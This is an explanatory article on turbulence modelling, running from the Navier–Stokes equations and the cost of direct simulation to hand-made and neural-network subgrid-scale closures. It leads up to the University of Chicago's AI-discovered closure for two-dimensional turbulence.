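# The University of Chicago's AI-Discovered Equation for Modelling Turbulence

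## Why small eddies have to be modelled

On 10 February 2026, *Physical Review Letters* published an equation for how small eddies in a turbulent fluid affect large ones. Karan Jakhar, Yifei Guan and Pedram Hassanzadeh found it at the University of Chicago using equation discovery, a kind of machine learning that returns a short formula instead of a trained network. The article's preprint, *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure* (2025), reports that the algorithm chose the formula from a library of 930 candidate terms and that the researchers could then derive it by hand. The formula applies to two-dimensional turbulence, a simplified stand-in for the atmosphere and the ocean. The university's announcement, *Scientists pair AI and human knowledge to tackle notoriously difficult physics question*, describes it as a more efficient way to compute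 how eddies of different sizes interact, with possible uses from climate models to the flows inside the sun.

### Eddies and the equations of motion

Turbulence is the irregular, swirling motion of a fluid whose internal friction is too weak to keep the flow smooth. Ocean currents and the smoke above a forest fire are turbulent. A turbulent flow contains eddies of very different sizes, which act on one another. In the atmosphere, the largest are weather systems thousands of kilometres across and the smallest measure about a millimetre. *Exactly Divergence-free Hybrid Discontinuous Galerkin Method for Incompressible Turbulent Flows* (2020) puts this range at more than nine orders of magnitude.

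The Navier–Stokes equations, which date from the nineteenth century, govern all of this motion. For a fluid of constant density they are

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial t} + u_j\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} + \nu\nabla^2 u_i + f_i, \qquad \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i} = 0.$$

Here $u_i$ is the velocity in direction $i$, $p$ is the pressure divided by the density, $\nu$ is the viscosity and $f_i$ is any outside force. An index that appears twice in a term is summed over all directions. The left side of the momentum equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it travels. The right side gives the contributions to that acceleration from pressure differences, friction with neighbouring parcels and outside forces. The equation after it means that as much fluid leaves any small region as enters it.

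Nearly all the difficulty comes from one term, $u_j\,\partial u_i/\partial x_j$, in which the velocity multiplies its own gradient. For a single wave in one dimension, $u = \sin kx$, this product is $k \sin kx \cos kx = \tfrac{k}{2}\sin 2kx$, a wave with half the original wavelength. The new wave interacts with the old one and with itself, so motion at one size produces motion at others. Friction eventually stops the spread to smaller sizes, because the viscous term grows with the square of $k$.

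How far the motion gets before friction stops it depends on the Reynolds number. For eddies of speed $U$ and size $L$, the inertial term is about $U^2/L$ and the viscous term about $\nu U/L^2$. Their ratio is

$$Re = \frac{UL}{\nu}.$$

In 1941 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov estimated the size of the smallest eddies in three-dimensional turbulence. Large eddies pass energy to smaller ones at a rate of about $\varepsilon = U^3/L$ per unit of mass, and friction must dissipate it at the same rate. The only length one can form from $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ is $\eta = (\nu^3/\varepsilon)^{1/4}$, which works out to $L\,Re^{-3/4}$. Below this length, the Kolmogorov scale, friction smooths the flow.

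A separate mathematical question is whether solutions of these equations can "blow up", with the velocity becoming infinite in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that they can in three dimensions when a specially constructed outside force drives the fluid (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). The proof has little bearing on how to model turbulence, as Schneider (2026) argues in *Headlines and inside stories*, because the turbulence that modellers deal with dissipates its energy at a small but finite scale.

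### The cost of computing every eddy

Direct numerical simulation (DNS) is the straightforward way to predict a turbulent flow. It steps the Navier–Stokes equations forward in time on a grid fine enough to resolve the smallest eddies. Where researchers have enough computing power to run DNS, they treat its output as the truth.

They can seldom afford it. A cube of side $L$ needs about $L/\eta$ grid points in each direction, so the total, by the standard estimate in *Influence of the spatial resolution on fine-scale features in DNS of turbulence* (2014), is

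$$N \approx \left(\frac{L}{\eta}\right)^3 \sim Re^{9/4}.$$

A finer grid also requires shorter time steps, which adds a further factor of about $Re^{3/4}$. Under Kolmogorov's theory, total computing work therefore grows as $Re^3$, so doubling the Reynolds number multiplies the work by eight. *Anomalous Scaling of Structure Functions and Dynamic Constraints on Turbulence Simulations* argues that the work grows faster, as $Re^4$.

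*Data-driven modeling of multiscale phenomena with applications to fluid turbulence* (Choi, Ugliotti and colleagues, 2026) puts the Reynolds number of atmospheric jets and ocean currents between $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$. Raising these values to the power of 9/4 gives about $3 \times 10^{22}$ grid points at the lower end and $10^{27}$ at the upper end. At the lower end, storing the velocity at one instant, with three eight-byte components per point, would take some 760,000 exabytes.

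Walls change the exponents, but DNS remains just as impractical. *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) estimates the computation needed to simulate the turbulent layer that forms along a flat plate. For DNS, it rises as $Re^{2.91}$. For a coarse simulation that models both the small eddies and the flow next to the wall, it rises only as $Re^{1.14}$. A tenfold increase in Reynolds number therefore multiplies the computation by about 800 for DNS and about 14 for the coarse simulation.

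That coarse simulation is a large-eddy simulation (LES), which computes the large eddies and models the effect of the smaller ones. In the Chicago group's earlier paper, *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023) ran a two-dimensional DNS with 1,024 points along each side. They also ran LES of the same flow with as few as 128 points along each side and time steps ten times as long. The coarsest LES updates 64 times fewer points a tenth as often, so it makes 640 times fewer point updates. The group also followed a common rule of thumb that the LES grid should be fine enough to hold at least 80% of the kinetic energy.

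Weather and climate models have the same problem on a larger scale, and they also need formulas for many small-scale processes besides turbulence. Jakhar and colleagues call the shortcomings of these formulas the main source of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge) in weather forecasts and climate projections, especially for extreme events. An equation for two-dimensional eddies could fix only some of these shortcomings.

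### Filtering and the subgrid stress

To model the small eddies, one first has to define them. The usual way is to smooth the velocity field with a filter, a weighted average over the neighbourhood of each point:

$$\bar{u}_i(\mathbf{x}) = \int G(\mathbf{r})\, u_i(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r})\, d\mathbf{r}, \qquad G(\mathbf{r}) = \frac{6}{\pi\Delta^2}\, e^{-6|\mathbf{r}|^2/\Delta^2}.$$

The weights $G$ add up to one, and this version is the Gaussian filter in two dimensions. Its variance in each direction is $\Delta^2/12$, where $\Delta$ is the filter width. The factor of 12 is a convention that gives the filter the same variance as a plain average over a box of side $\Delta$.

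A Gaussian filter of width $\Delta$ shrinks a wave of wavenumber $k$ (length $2\pi/k$) by the factor $e^{-k^2\Delta^2/24}$. A wave four filter widths long keeps 90% of its height, a wave one filter width long keeps 19%, and a wave half a filter width long practically vanishes. The transition between "large" and "small" eddies is therefore gradual and centred near $\Delta$. In the Chicago work, $\Delta$ is twice the LES grid spacing, which is the length of the shortest wave the grid can represent.

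Now apply the filter to the momentum equation. Because the fluid is incompressible, the awkward term $u_j\,\partial u_i/\partial x_j$ equals $\partial(u_i u_j)/\partial x_j$. On a uniform grid it makes no difference whether one filters before or after taking a derivative, so every term with a single velocity or pressure in it keeps its form and merely acquires a bar. The exception is the term with two velocities, which becomes $\partial\,\overline{u_i u_j}/\partial x_j$, the derivative of a filtered product. An LES has no access to that product, since it carries only $\bar{u}_i$ and $\bar{u}_j$. So one writes the term with the product of the filtered velocities instead, and moves the difference to the right-hand side:

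$$\frac{\partial \bar{u}_i}{\partial t} + \frac{\partial (\bar{u}_i\bar{u}_j)}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{\partial \bar{p}}{\partial x_i} + \nu\nabla^2\bar{u}_i + \bar{f}_i - \frac{\partial \tau_{ij}}{\partial x_j}, \qquad \tau_{ij} = \overline{u_i u_j} - \bar{u}_i\bar{u}_j.$$

The quantity $\tau_{ij}$ is the subgrid stress. With the correct $\tau_{ij}$, this equation would describe the evolution of the filtered flow exactly, and its last term contains the entire effect of the small eddies on the large ones. In two dimensions, the stress consists of three numbers at each point, $\tau_{xx}$, $\tau_{yy}$ and $\tau_{xy}$.

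The average of a product differs from the product of the averages. Suppose half the fluid in a small region moves right at one metre per second and the other half moves left at the same speed. The average velocity is zero, and so is its square, but the average of the squared velocity is one. Still fluid would also have an average velocity of zero, but it would have no stress. The two cases are therefore identical in an LES that carries only the average velocity.

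A Gaussian filter loses less information than this example suggests. It damps short waves without removing them, so one could in principle undo the smoothing given the filtered field on the fine DNS grid. Moving the field to the coarse grid permanently destroys information because it removes waves too short for that grid to represent.

Deriving an exact equation for the stress does not help either because, as Choi and colleagues point out, the nonlinear term brings further unknowns into that equation, and these would need equations of their own. At some point a modeller has to stop adding equations and use a closure, which is a formula or trained network that computes $\tau_{ij}$ from the resolved flow.

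To see what a good closure should produce, researchers run a DNS, filter it, and transfer the result to the coarse grid. This filtered DNS shows the flow and stress that a perfect LES would have, but the "true" stress depends on the choice of filter. Jakhar and colleagues found in 2023 that a Gaussian filter and a box filter gave nearly the same stress for the same flow, while applying one after the other roughly doubled it. A filter that removes all waves beyond a fixed wavenumber gave a much weaker stress with much finer features.

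### Two-dimensional turbulence

Most of the work on the Chicago equation concerns two-dimensional flow. Researchers study it because large-scale flow in the atmosphere and ocean is mostly horizontal. Weather systems can be thousands of kilometres wide in a layer of air only about ten kilometres deep, and the Earth's rotation and the layering of air by density further limit vertical motion. The two-dimensional model leaves out a great deal, including clouds, heat and coastlines, but a full DNS of it requires little enough computation to provide reference data. Researchers have also tested closures on this kind of flow for decades.

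The standard set-up is a square whose opposite edges join, so fluid leaving on the right re-enters on the left. A steady, wave-shaped force stirs the fluid. Jakhar and colleagues varied the stirring and the effect of the planet's rotation across four versions, producing some flows dominated by jets and others full of vortices.

In three-dimensional turbulence, the flow can stretch a vortex along its axis and make it spin faster. This cannot happen in two dimensions, where the axis of every vortex is perpendicular to the plane of the flow. Apart from the effects of friction and forcing, each parcel of fluid therefore keeps its vorticity $\omega$, the local spin of the fluid, as it moves. As a result, the inertial term conserves both the kinetic energy $E = \tfrac12 u_i u_i$ and the enstrophy $Z = \tfrac12\omega^2$, each summed over the whole flow.

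Together, the two constraints determine the directions in which energy and enstrophy move. Enstrophy at wavenumber $k$ is $k^2$ times the energy there, so small eddies have more enstrophy per unit of energy than large ones. Suppose one unit of energy at wavenumber $k$ spreads to eddies twice as large (wavenumber $k/2$) and half as large (wavenumber $2k$). If the larger eddies receive a share $a$ and the smaller ones a share $b$, then conserving energy requires $a + b = 1$, and conserving enstrophy requires $a/4 + 4b = 1$. The solution is $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, so four fifths of the energy goes to the larger eddies and four fifths of the enstrophy goes to the smaller ones.

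In two-dimensional turbulence, energy moves to large scales, which physicists call the inverse cascade, and enstrophy moves to small scales, which they call the direct cascade. In three dimensions, energy on average moves to the small eddies. Two-dimensional flow is therefore a demanding test for a closure, because a model that only removes energy from the large eddies gets the direction of the inverse cascade wrong.

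### Energy transfer and backscatter

The exchange of energy between resolved and unresolved eddies has a precise local measure. Multiply the filtered momentum equation by $\bar{u}_i$, and it turns into an equation for the kinetic energy of the resolved flow. The stress term splits in two:

$$-\bar{u}_i\frac{\partial \tau_{ij}}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{\partial(\bar{u}_i\tau_{ij})}{\partial x_j} + \tau_{ij}S_{ij}, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac12\left(\frac{\partial \bar{u}_i}{\partial x_j} + \frac{\partial \bar{u}_j}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

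The derivative of $\bar{u}_i\tau_{ij}$ only carries energy from place to place and adds up to zero over the whole square. What remains is the product of the stress with $S_{ij}$, the resolved strain rate, which measures how fast the large-scale flow is stretching and squeezing the fluid. With the sign reversed, that product is the energy transfer:

$$P = -\tau_{ij}S_{ij}.$$

The large eddies lose energy to the small ones where $P$ is positive and gain energy from them where $P$ is negative. This gain is called backscatter. On average over a two-dimensional flow, there is no net transfer of energy down to the small scales, but Jakhar and colleagues stress in their 2023 paper that energy goes both ways at individual points, and that a closure may need to capture both directions.

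For example, a large-scale flow might stretch the fluid from left to right and squeeze it from top to bottom. A small round eddy in this flow becomes long and thin, and the fluid inside it then moves mostly left and right. So $\tau_{xx}$ exceeds $\tau_{yy}$, while $S_{xx}$ is positive and $S_{yy}$ is negative and equal in size. This makes $P$ negative, which means the eddy loses energy to the large-scale flow as it thins.

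More generally, in two dimensions

$$P = -2\,a\,s\cos 2\theta,$$

where $s$ is the strength of the strain, $a$ is the strength of the stress (leaving out the part that pushes equally in all directions, which transfers no energy), and $\theta$ is the angle between the direction of greatest stretching and the direction of greatest stress. At 45 degrees the transfer is zero however strong the stress is. Near that angle, an error of a few degrees can turn a loss of energy into a gain. A closure can therefore match the stress closely and still get the energy transfer badly wrong.

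Enstrophy has a measure of the same kind,

$$P_Z = -\left(\overline{u_j\omega} - \bar{u}_j\bar{\omega}\right)\frac{\partial\bar{\omega}}{\partial x_j},$$

in which the bracket is the transport of vorticity by unresolved eddies. Positive values again mean a transfer to the small scales. A closure may do well on $P_Z$ and badly on $P$, so it is worth checking both.

### Offline and online tests

An offline, or a priori, test evaluates a closure without running an LES. The researcher feeds the closure the filtered velocity from DNS and compares the resulting map of $\tau_{ij}$ with the true one. The usual score is the pattern correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed over all points of the two maps. A score of 1 means a perfect match in shape. The score ignores overall size, so a closure that gave exactly half the true stress everywhere would still score 1. Researchers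 can compute the same score for maps of $P$ and $P_Z$.

In an online test, or a posteriori test, the closure runs inside an LES and supplies the stress at every time step. Turbulence is chaotic, so even in an excellent LES, individual eddies soon end up in different places from those in the DNS. Over long runs, researchers therefore compare statistics. They look at the spectrum, which is how much energy or enstrophy eddies of each size contain, and at how often extreme values of vorticity occur. These comparisons require a stable simulation. In an unstable run, spurious short waves appear and grow until the numbers overflow.

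A closure that works offline can fail online because its inputs are different. Offline, every input is a correct filtered flow, and an error in one snapshot has no effect on the next. Online, the closure's errors alter the flow it receives at later steps, so an error that always adds a little energy compounds. If it raised the energy by a tenth of a percent per step and nothing else removed the surplus, the total would be about 22,000 times too large after 10,000 steps. Comparing stress maps snapshot by snapshot would not reveal an error that small.

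A closure's offline accuracy can be a poor guide to how it performs in a simulation. In their 2023 study, Jakhar and colleagues examined a closure whose stress typically had a pattern correlation above 0.95 with the true stress, but every LES they ran with it blew up. Closures that treat the small eddies as extra friction have a correlation below 0.5, which is poor by the offline standard, yet LES with them can run stably and give reasonable results. The 2023 paper also cites an older finding that a high correlation is necessary for a successful closure, though not sufficient. That can be true only if success means more than a stable and usable simulation. Weather and climate modellers need at least a stable simulation, and modellers have mostly chosen the closures that act as friction.

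## Closures made by hand, 1963 to the 2000s

Modellers class closures that act as friction as functional. A functional closure is meant to remove energy from the resolved flow at about the right rate, even if its stress looks nothing like the true one. A structural closure is meant to reproduce the true stress, on the assumption that a correct stress will also transfer the right amount of energy.

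### Small eddies as friction

The best-known functional closure came out of weather research. Smagorinsky (1963), in *General Circulation Experiments With the Primitive Equations*, simulated the general circulation of the atmosphere at the US Weather Bureau. The model was very coarse: Smagorinsky computed the horizontal wind at only two heights. To represent the missing eddies, the closure gives the fluid an extra viscosity $\nu_e$ that varies with the local flow:

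$$\tau_{ij} = -2\nu_e S_{ij}, \qquad \nu_e = (C_s\Delta)^2|S|, \qquad |S| = \sqrt{2S_{ij}S_{ij}}.$$

The formula leaves out the part of the stress that pushes equally in all directions, which modellers add to the pressure. The form of $\nu_e$ follows from its units, a length times a speed. The length is the filter width, and the speed is the velocity difference across that width, about $\Delta|S|$. That leaves only the constant $C_s$ to choose.

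Putting this stress into the energy transfer $P = -\tau_{ij}S_{ij}$ gives

$$P = (C_s\Delta)^2|S|^3,$$

which is never negative. The closure takes energy from the large eddies everywhere and can produce no backscatter.

The usual constant, 0.17, makes this drain match the energy cascade of three-dimensional turbulence. In Kolmogorov's theory, the energy per unit of wavenumber is $\alpha\varepsilon^{2/3}k^{-5/3}$, with $\alpha$ about 1.5. Adding up the strain of all eddies with wavenumbers below $\pi/\Delta$ gives an average $|S|^2$ of $\tfrac32\alpha\varepsilon^{2/3}(\pi/\Delta)^{4/3}$. If one sets the average of $P$ equal to $\varepsilon$, and takes the average of $|S|^3$ to be the average of $|S|^2$ raised to the power 3/2, then

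$$C_s = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{2}{3\alpha}\right)^{3/4} \approx 0.17.$$

Jakhar and colleagues used the same value for the Smagorinsky closure in their 2025 comparisons. However, their flows are two-dimensional and have no net cascade of energy to small scales, which the constant is meant to match.

The physicist Cecil Leith proposed an eddy viscosity better suited to two dimensions, where enstrophy is what moves to small scales:

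$$\nu_e = (C_l\Delta)^3|\nabla\bar\omega|.$$

Leith's eddy viscosity acts on the vorticity and removes enstrophy at the rate $\nu_e|\nabla\bar\omega|^2$, so its effect is strongest where vorticity changes sharply, as at the edge of a vortex. The viscosity is positive everywhere, so the closure has no backscatter either.

### A coefficient computed during the run

No single value of $C_s$ suits every flow. In *Large-eddy simulation of the turbulent mixing layer*, Vreman, Geurts and Kuerten (1997) cite values from 0.1 for channel flow to 0.2 for turbulence that is statistically the same in all directions. Since $\nu_e$ is proportional to the square of $C_s$, these values change the viscosity by a factor of four. The formula also drains energy from smooth shear flows with no small eddies, because those flows still have a strain rate.

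In 1991, Germano, Piomelli and colleagues replaced the constant with a coefficient computed as the simulation runs. Their dynamic procedure uses the smallest resolved eddies to estimate the effect of the unresolved ones. It smooths the LES velocity a second time with a wider filter, usually twice as wide and written here as a hat. The eddies between the two filter widths then produce a stress that depends only on resolved quantities:

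$$L_{ij} = \widehat{\bar u_i\bar u_j} - \hat{\bar u}_i\hat{\bar u}_j = T_{ij} - \hat\tau_{ij}.$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the subgrid stress that a still coarser LES would need. Neither $T_{ij}$ nor $\tau_{ij}$ is available, but their difference is. If Smagorinsky's formula holds at both filter widths with the same coefficient $C = C_s^2$, the identity becomes $C M_{ij} = L_{ij}$, in which $M_{ij}$ also depends only on the resolved flow. (The part of $L_{ij}$ that pushes equally in all directions drops out.)

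In three dimensions this gives five equations for one unknown, so generally no value of $C$ satisfies them all. Lilly (1992), in *A proposed modification of the Germano subgrid-scale closure method*, took the least-squares solution,

$$C = \frac{M_{ij}L_{ij}}{M_{ij}M_{ij}},$$

which also removed a singularity from the original procedure. The dynamic closure has a clear advantage over a fixed constant, since its stress vanishes in smooth flow and at solid walls, as it should.

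$C$ can also be negative when it is calculated point by point. A negative viscosity means backscatter, which is desirable in principle, but simulations that keep the negative values become unstable. Ghosal, Lund and Moin (1992), in *A local dynamic model for large eddy simulation*, traced the instability to how long $C$ stays negative in one place, because the velocity there grows exponentially while $C$ is negative. In a real flow, backscatter stops when the small eddies have no more energy to transfer. Smagorinsky's formula doesn't include that energy, so it can't stop the transfer when the energy runs out.

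Modellers therefore average the top and bottom of the fraction over directions in which the flow is statistically uniform, and set any remaining negative values to zero. This second step, called clipping, removes the backscatter along with the instability. Jakhar and colleagues clipped both the dynamic Smagorinsky and dynamic Leith closures they used for comparison.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried to keep the backscatter, by adding an equation that tracks the energy of the small eddies, so that the total energy cannot diverge even where $C$ is negative. In simulations of decaying turbulence, they found a roughly bell-shaped distribution of $C$ with a mean of about 0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. That would put about 43% of points below zero, where clipping would change them. Simpler versions that did not allow negative values still gave better results, and Ghosal and colleagues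 recommended those for practical use.

### Why the stress comes out wrong

An eddy viscosity sets both the strength and the direction of the stress. In two dimensions, a positive eddy viscosity fixes the angle $\theta$ between greatest stretching and greatest stress at 90 degrees everywhere, which drains the most energy possible from the large eddies for a given stress and strain. The angle of the true stress varies, and where it is below 45 degrees, the stress returns energy to the large eddies.

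This explains why the pattern correlations of these closures stay below 0.5. Vreman and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.3 for the Smagorinsky closure in several three-dimensional flows. Changing $C_s$ cannot raise the pattern correlation, which does not depend on overall size.

The fixed alignment also makes it impossible to get both the stress and the energy drain right. If the stress has the correct strength, it drains too much energy, and if it drains the correct amount, it is too weak. In simulations by Vreman and colleagues, the dynamic Smagorinsky closure had a reasonable drain but less than half the true stress. They considered this better than draining too much energy.

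A closure that drains too much energy weakens extremes in particular. Under Smagorinsky's formula, a region with twice the strain loses energy eight times as fast, so the closure acts most strongly on the most violent parts of the flow. In an atmospheric model, these include the extreme weather that forecasters most want to predict.

### The nonlinear gradient model

The main structural closure dates from the 1970s. Anthony Leonard published the idea in 1975, and Clark, Ferziger and Reynolds (1979), in *Evaluation of subgrid-scale models using an accurately simulated turbulent flow*, tested closures for LES against a computed flow. The formula is

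$$\tau_{ij} = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\frac{\partial\bar u_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial\bar u_j}{\partial x_k}.$$

NGM2, the nonlinear gradient model cut off after its second-order term, is the first term of a Taylor expansion of the stress in powers of the filter width. It is also called the gradient model, the Clark model or the tensor-diffusivity model. It has no constant to tune, because its coefficient, $\Delta^2/12$, is the variance of the filter.

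NGM2 and an eddy viscosity give different stresses in a steady shear flow. Suppose the fluid moves to the right at a speed $u = sy$ that increases with height. Filtering leaves this velocity unchanged, and the variance of $u$ within the filter gives a true stress of $\tau_{xx} = s^2\Delta^2/12$. The shear stress $\tau_{xy}$ is zero, so no energy passes to small eddies. NGM2 gives exactly these values. Smagorinsky's formula, with the usual constant, gives $\tau_{xx} = 0$ and $\tau_{xy} = -0.029\,s^2\Delta^2$, so it wrongly removes energy from the flow.

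Clark and colleagues ran an early offline test. Their 1977 report, *Evaluation of subgrid-scale turbulence models using a fully simulated turbulent flow*, describes a three-dimensional simulation, with 64 points along each side, that reproduced the turbulence behind a grid in a wind tunnel. A simulation this small could resolve nearly all the friction only at a low Reynolds number. They filtered the result and compared the exact terms with the modelled ones. They found that the models were accurate for the terms that involve the large-scale velocity but only moderately accurate for the stress from the small eddies alone, and their attempts to find better models failed.

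Later tests confirmed that NGM2 reproduces the total stress well. Vreman and colleagues report correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 for NGM2 and a close relative, the similarity model, in several three-dimensional flows. One of their sources is *On the properties of similarity subgridscale models*, for which Liu, Meneveau and Katz measured a turbulent jet in the laboratory. The similarity model calculates the stress from the filtered velocity as if it were the full velocity, and its expansion also begins with NGM2. In two-dimensional flow, NGM2's correlation is above 0.9.

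Simulations with NGM2 nevertheless blew up in study after study, in two dimensions as well as three. The force that the closure exerts on the resolved flow suggests why. For an incompressible fluid,

$$-\frac{\partial\tau_{ij}}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,S_{jk}\,\frac{\partial^2\bar u_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}.$$

This has the form of a viscous force whose viscosity depends on direction. The viscosity is positive in directions where the flow squeezes the fluid and negative where the flow stretches it. An incompressible flow that squeezes fluid in one direction must stretch it in another, so some short waves grow wherever there is strain. That growth is partly correct, because real small eddies do return energy to larger ones, but it also amplifies numerical errors. Researchers in the 1990s generally blamed the instability on too little drain, too much backscatter or both,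 and Jakhar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the exact reasons were still unclear.

### Repairs in three dimensions

The simplest way to fix NGM2 is to clip it, setting the stress to zero wherever it would return energy. Another is to add an eddy viscosity, which makes a mixed model. Clark and colleagues added Smagorinsky's closure, but the combination still drained too much energy, as Smagorinsky's closure does on its own. In the 1990s modellers used the dynamic version of that closure instead.

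Vreman and colleagues compared these options in a mixing layer, the region between two streams that flow in opposite directions. The layer rolls up into four large vortices, which merge into two and then one as the flow becomes turbulent. At a low Reynolds number, they could run a DNS with 192 cells along each side, compared with 32 for the LES. At a higher Reynolds number, DNS was not feasible, so they checked whether the layer's statistics kept the same shape as it thickened, as they should in a mature mixing layer.

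| Closure | Low Reynolds number, compared with filtered DNS | Higher Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|
| None | Too much energy in the smallest resolved eddies | Unstable |
| Smagorinsky | Far too much drain early on; two vortices form instead of four | With the constant cut to 0.10, turbulence starts late and the drain is then too weak |
| NGM2 with clipping | Generally worse than no closure | Unstable |
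| Similarity model | Total drain about right, but too little from the smallest eddies | Unstable |
| Dynamic Smagorinsky | Good drain; stress less than half its true size | Stable, with the most consistent statistics |
| NGM2 plus dynamic Smagorinsky | Second most accurate overall | Stable |
| Similarity model plus dynamic Smagorinsky | Most accurate overall | Stable |

Clipping was not enough, because it stopped NGM2 from returning energy but added no drain for the smallest eddies, which went on accumulating energy. The mixed models worked because the structural part supplied most of the stress and the eddy viscosity provided most of the energy drain. Of the two structural parts, NGM2 took less computation, since it needs no extra filtering. *Large-eddy simulation of the temporal mixing layer using the Clark model* (1996), by the same three researchers, had already reported that the two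 mixed models were equally accurate.

Other repairs changed the NGM2 formula itself. Regularisation smooths or damps the output so that short waves cannot grow. Modulation keeps the pattern of the stress but sets its strength using a separate estimate of the small eddies' energy. Modellers have used modified forms of NGM2 for the lowest layer of the atmosphere and for the ocean.

The mixed models produced less backscatter than the filtered DNS, but Vreman and colleagues saw little problem with this because backscatter in the mixing layer was only about 10% of the drain. Ghosal and colleagues cited DNS results in which similar amounts of energy moved in both directions. The choice of filter explains at least part of the difference. Earlier tests on channel flow had found similar amounts of energy moving each way with a sharp wavenumber cutoff, but less backscatter with Gaussian and box filters.

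In two dimensions, roughly equal amounts of energy flow each way even with a Gaussian filter, so backscatter is not a small correction. A mixed model helps little there, because NGM2 transfers no energy in two-dimensional flow. The eddy viscosity has to supply the entire transfer, and after clipping it can only remove energy. In *Physics-informed data-driven inference of an interpretable equivariant LES model*, Ugliotti, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that both the dynamic Smagorinsky closure and a dynamic mixed model removed far too much energy in two-dimensional tests, partly because of clipping.

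### Returning the energy separately

Ocean modellers, who deal with nearly two-dimensional flow, tried returning the drained energy to the resolved flow. In the scheme that Malte Jansen and Isaac Held published in 2014, an eddy viscosity drains energy at the smallest resolved scales, and a second term, either a negative viscosity or a random force, returns it at larger ones. The model tracks the energy removed, so the return cannot grow without limit. This addresses the same weakness that Ghosal and colleagues had identified in the dynamic closure two decades earlier.

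Such schemes can correct the energy budget, but they were not designed to reproduce the stress. A negative viscosity, like a positive one, forces the stress to align with the strain, but with the opposite sign. According to a 2020 review cited in Jakhar and colleagues' 2023 paper, operational climate models still had no backscatter in their ocean closures.

In about 2000, modellers of two-dimensional flow had to choose between an accurate stress and a stable simulation. Most chose stability, and work shifted from gradient closures to eddy viscosity.

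## Learning closures from simulation data, 2018 to 2023

Every hand-made closure starts from an assumption about the small eddies, for example that they act as friction. From about 2018, several groups tried to learn the closure from DNS data instead. Most used neural networks, which are formulas with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the output matches known examples, in this case from filtered DNS.

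### How a network learns a closure

Studies of two-dimensional flow often use vorticity instead of velocity. Taking the curl of the filtered momentum equation removes the pressure and leaves one equation with one unknown:

$$\frac{\partial\bar\omega}{\partial t} + \bar u_j\frac{\partial\bar\omega}{\partial x_j} = \nu\nabla^2\bar\omega + \Pi,$$

plus any forcing. $\Pi$ is the curl of the force that the subgrid stress exerts, so a single number per grid point now carries the whole effect of the small eddies.

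To build a training set, researchers filter DNS snapshots, move them to the LES grid and store three maps for each: the vorticity $\bar\omega$, the streamfunction $\bar\psi$ (a field whose gradients give the velocity) and the true $\Pi$. The network receives the first two maps and computes its own $\Pi$. The training program then measures the average squared error over $n$ snapshots,

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n}\left\|\Pi_m^{\text{network}} - \Pi_m^{\text{true}}\right\|^2,$$

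works out how each weight affects it, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. After many rounds, the researchers fix the weights and test the network, first offline on snapshots from separate DNS runs and then online in an LES.

This loss is an offline score, so a network can reach a very low loss and still make an LES blow up.

### Networks in two-dimensional turbulence

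In *Sub-grid modelling for two-dimensional turbulence using neural networks* (2018), Maulik, San and colleagues used a small network that works on one grid point at a time. It has 20 inputs: the vorticity and streamfunction at the point and its eight neighbours, plus the strain rate from Smagorinsky's formula and the vorticity gradient from Leith's. The data came from a DNS of unforced, decaying turbulence at a Reynolds number of 32,000. They used only five of the 40,000 snapshots, but each had 65,536 points on the coarse grid.

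To keep the LES stable, they set $\Pi$ to zero wherever it and $\nabla^2\bar\omega$ had opposite signs, because there it would sharpen the vorticity field instead of smoothing it. This step, again a form of clipping, discarded about half of the network's predictions. With clipping, the LES was stable at the training Reynolds number and at 64,000, and its energy spectrum had the expected slope.

Maulik and colleagues also found that offline error was a poor basis for choosing a network. A five-layer network had a larger training error than a two-layer one but gave a better spectrum in the simulation. Removing the Smagorinsky and Leith inputs barely changed the training error, but false large-scale structures then formed in the LES.

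A group at Rice University that included Guan and Hassanzadeh, who later worked on the Chicago equation, did not need clipping. In *Stable a posteriori LES of 2D turbulence using convolutional neural networks*, Guan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) also studied decaying turbulence, using a convolutional network. This type of network, designed for images, passes small filters over the whole map, layer after layer. The filters were five points wide, so after ten layers each value of $\Pi$ depended on a patch of flow more than 40 points wide. The network had 927,041 weights, compared with 3,651 in the earlier one.

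At a Reynolds number of 32,000, its $\Pi$ had a pattern correlation of 0.93 with the true $\Pi$. The correlation was 0.86 for the small network and 0.55 for the dynamic Smagorinsky closure. Guan and colleagues then varied the number of training snapshots, and scored points where $\Pi$ smooths the vorticity separately from points where $\Pi$ sharpens it, which they counted as backscatter.

| Training snapshots | Correlation, all points | Smoothing points | Backscatter points | LES with the network |
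|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 | Blew up |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | Blew up |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | Noisy, unphysical flow in some runs |
| 30,000 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 | Stable and accurate |
| 50,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.92 | Stable and accurate |

The simulation went from noisy to good when the correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.92, a threshold nobody could have known beforehand. Guan and colleagues warn that it may differ for other flows. They suspect that errors in backscatter caused the blow-ups, since the network learned backscatter worst when it had few snapshots. Clipping backscatter from their best network also made the LES worse. It drained too much energy and did about as well as an LES with the dynamic Smagorinsky closure.

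The network, trained at a Reynolds number of 8,000, gave a poor spectrum for the smallest resolved eddies at 32,000 and 64,000. Guan and colleagues fixed this with transfer learning, keeping the first eight layers unchanged and retraining the last two on 500 snapshots from the new flow, 1% of the original number. The retrained network was as accurate as one trained from scratch on 50,000 snapshots of that flow. With extra layers to convert between grids, they reached 128,000, 16 times the original Reynolds number.

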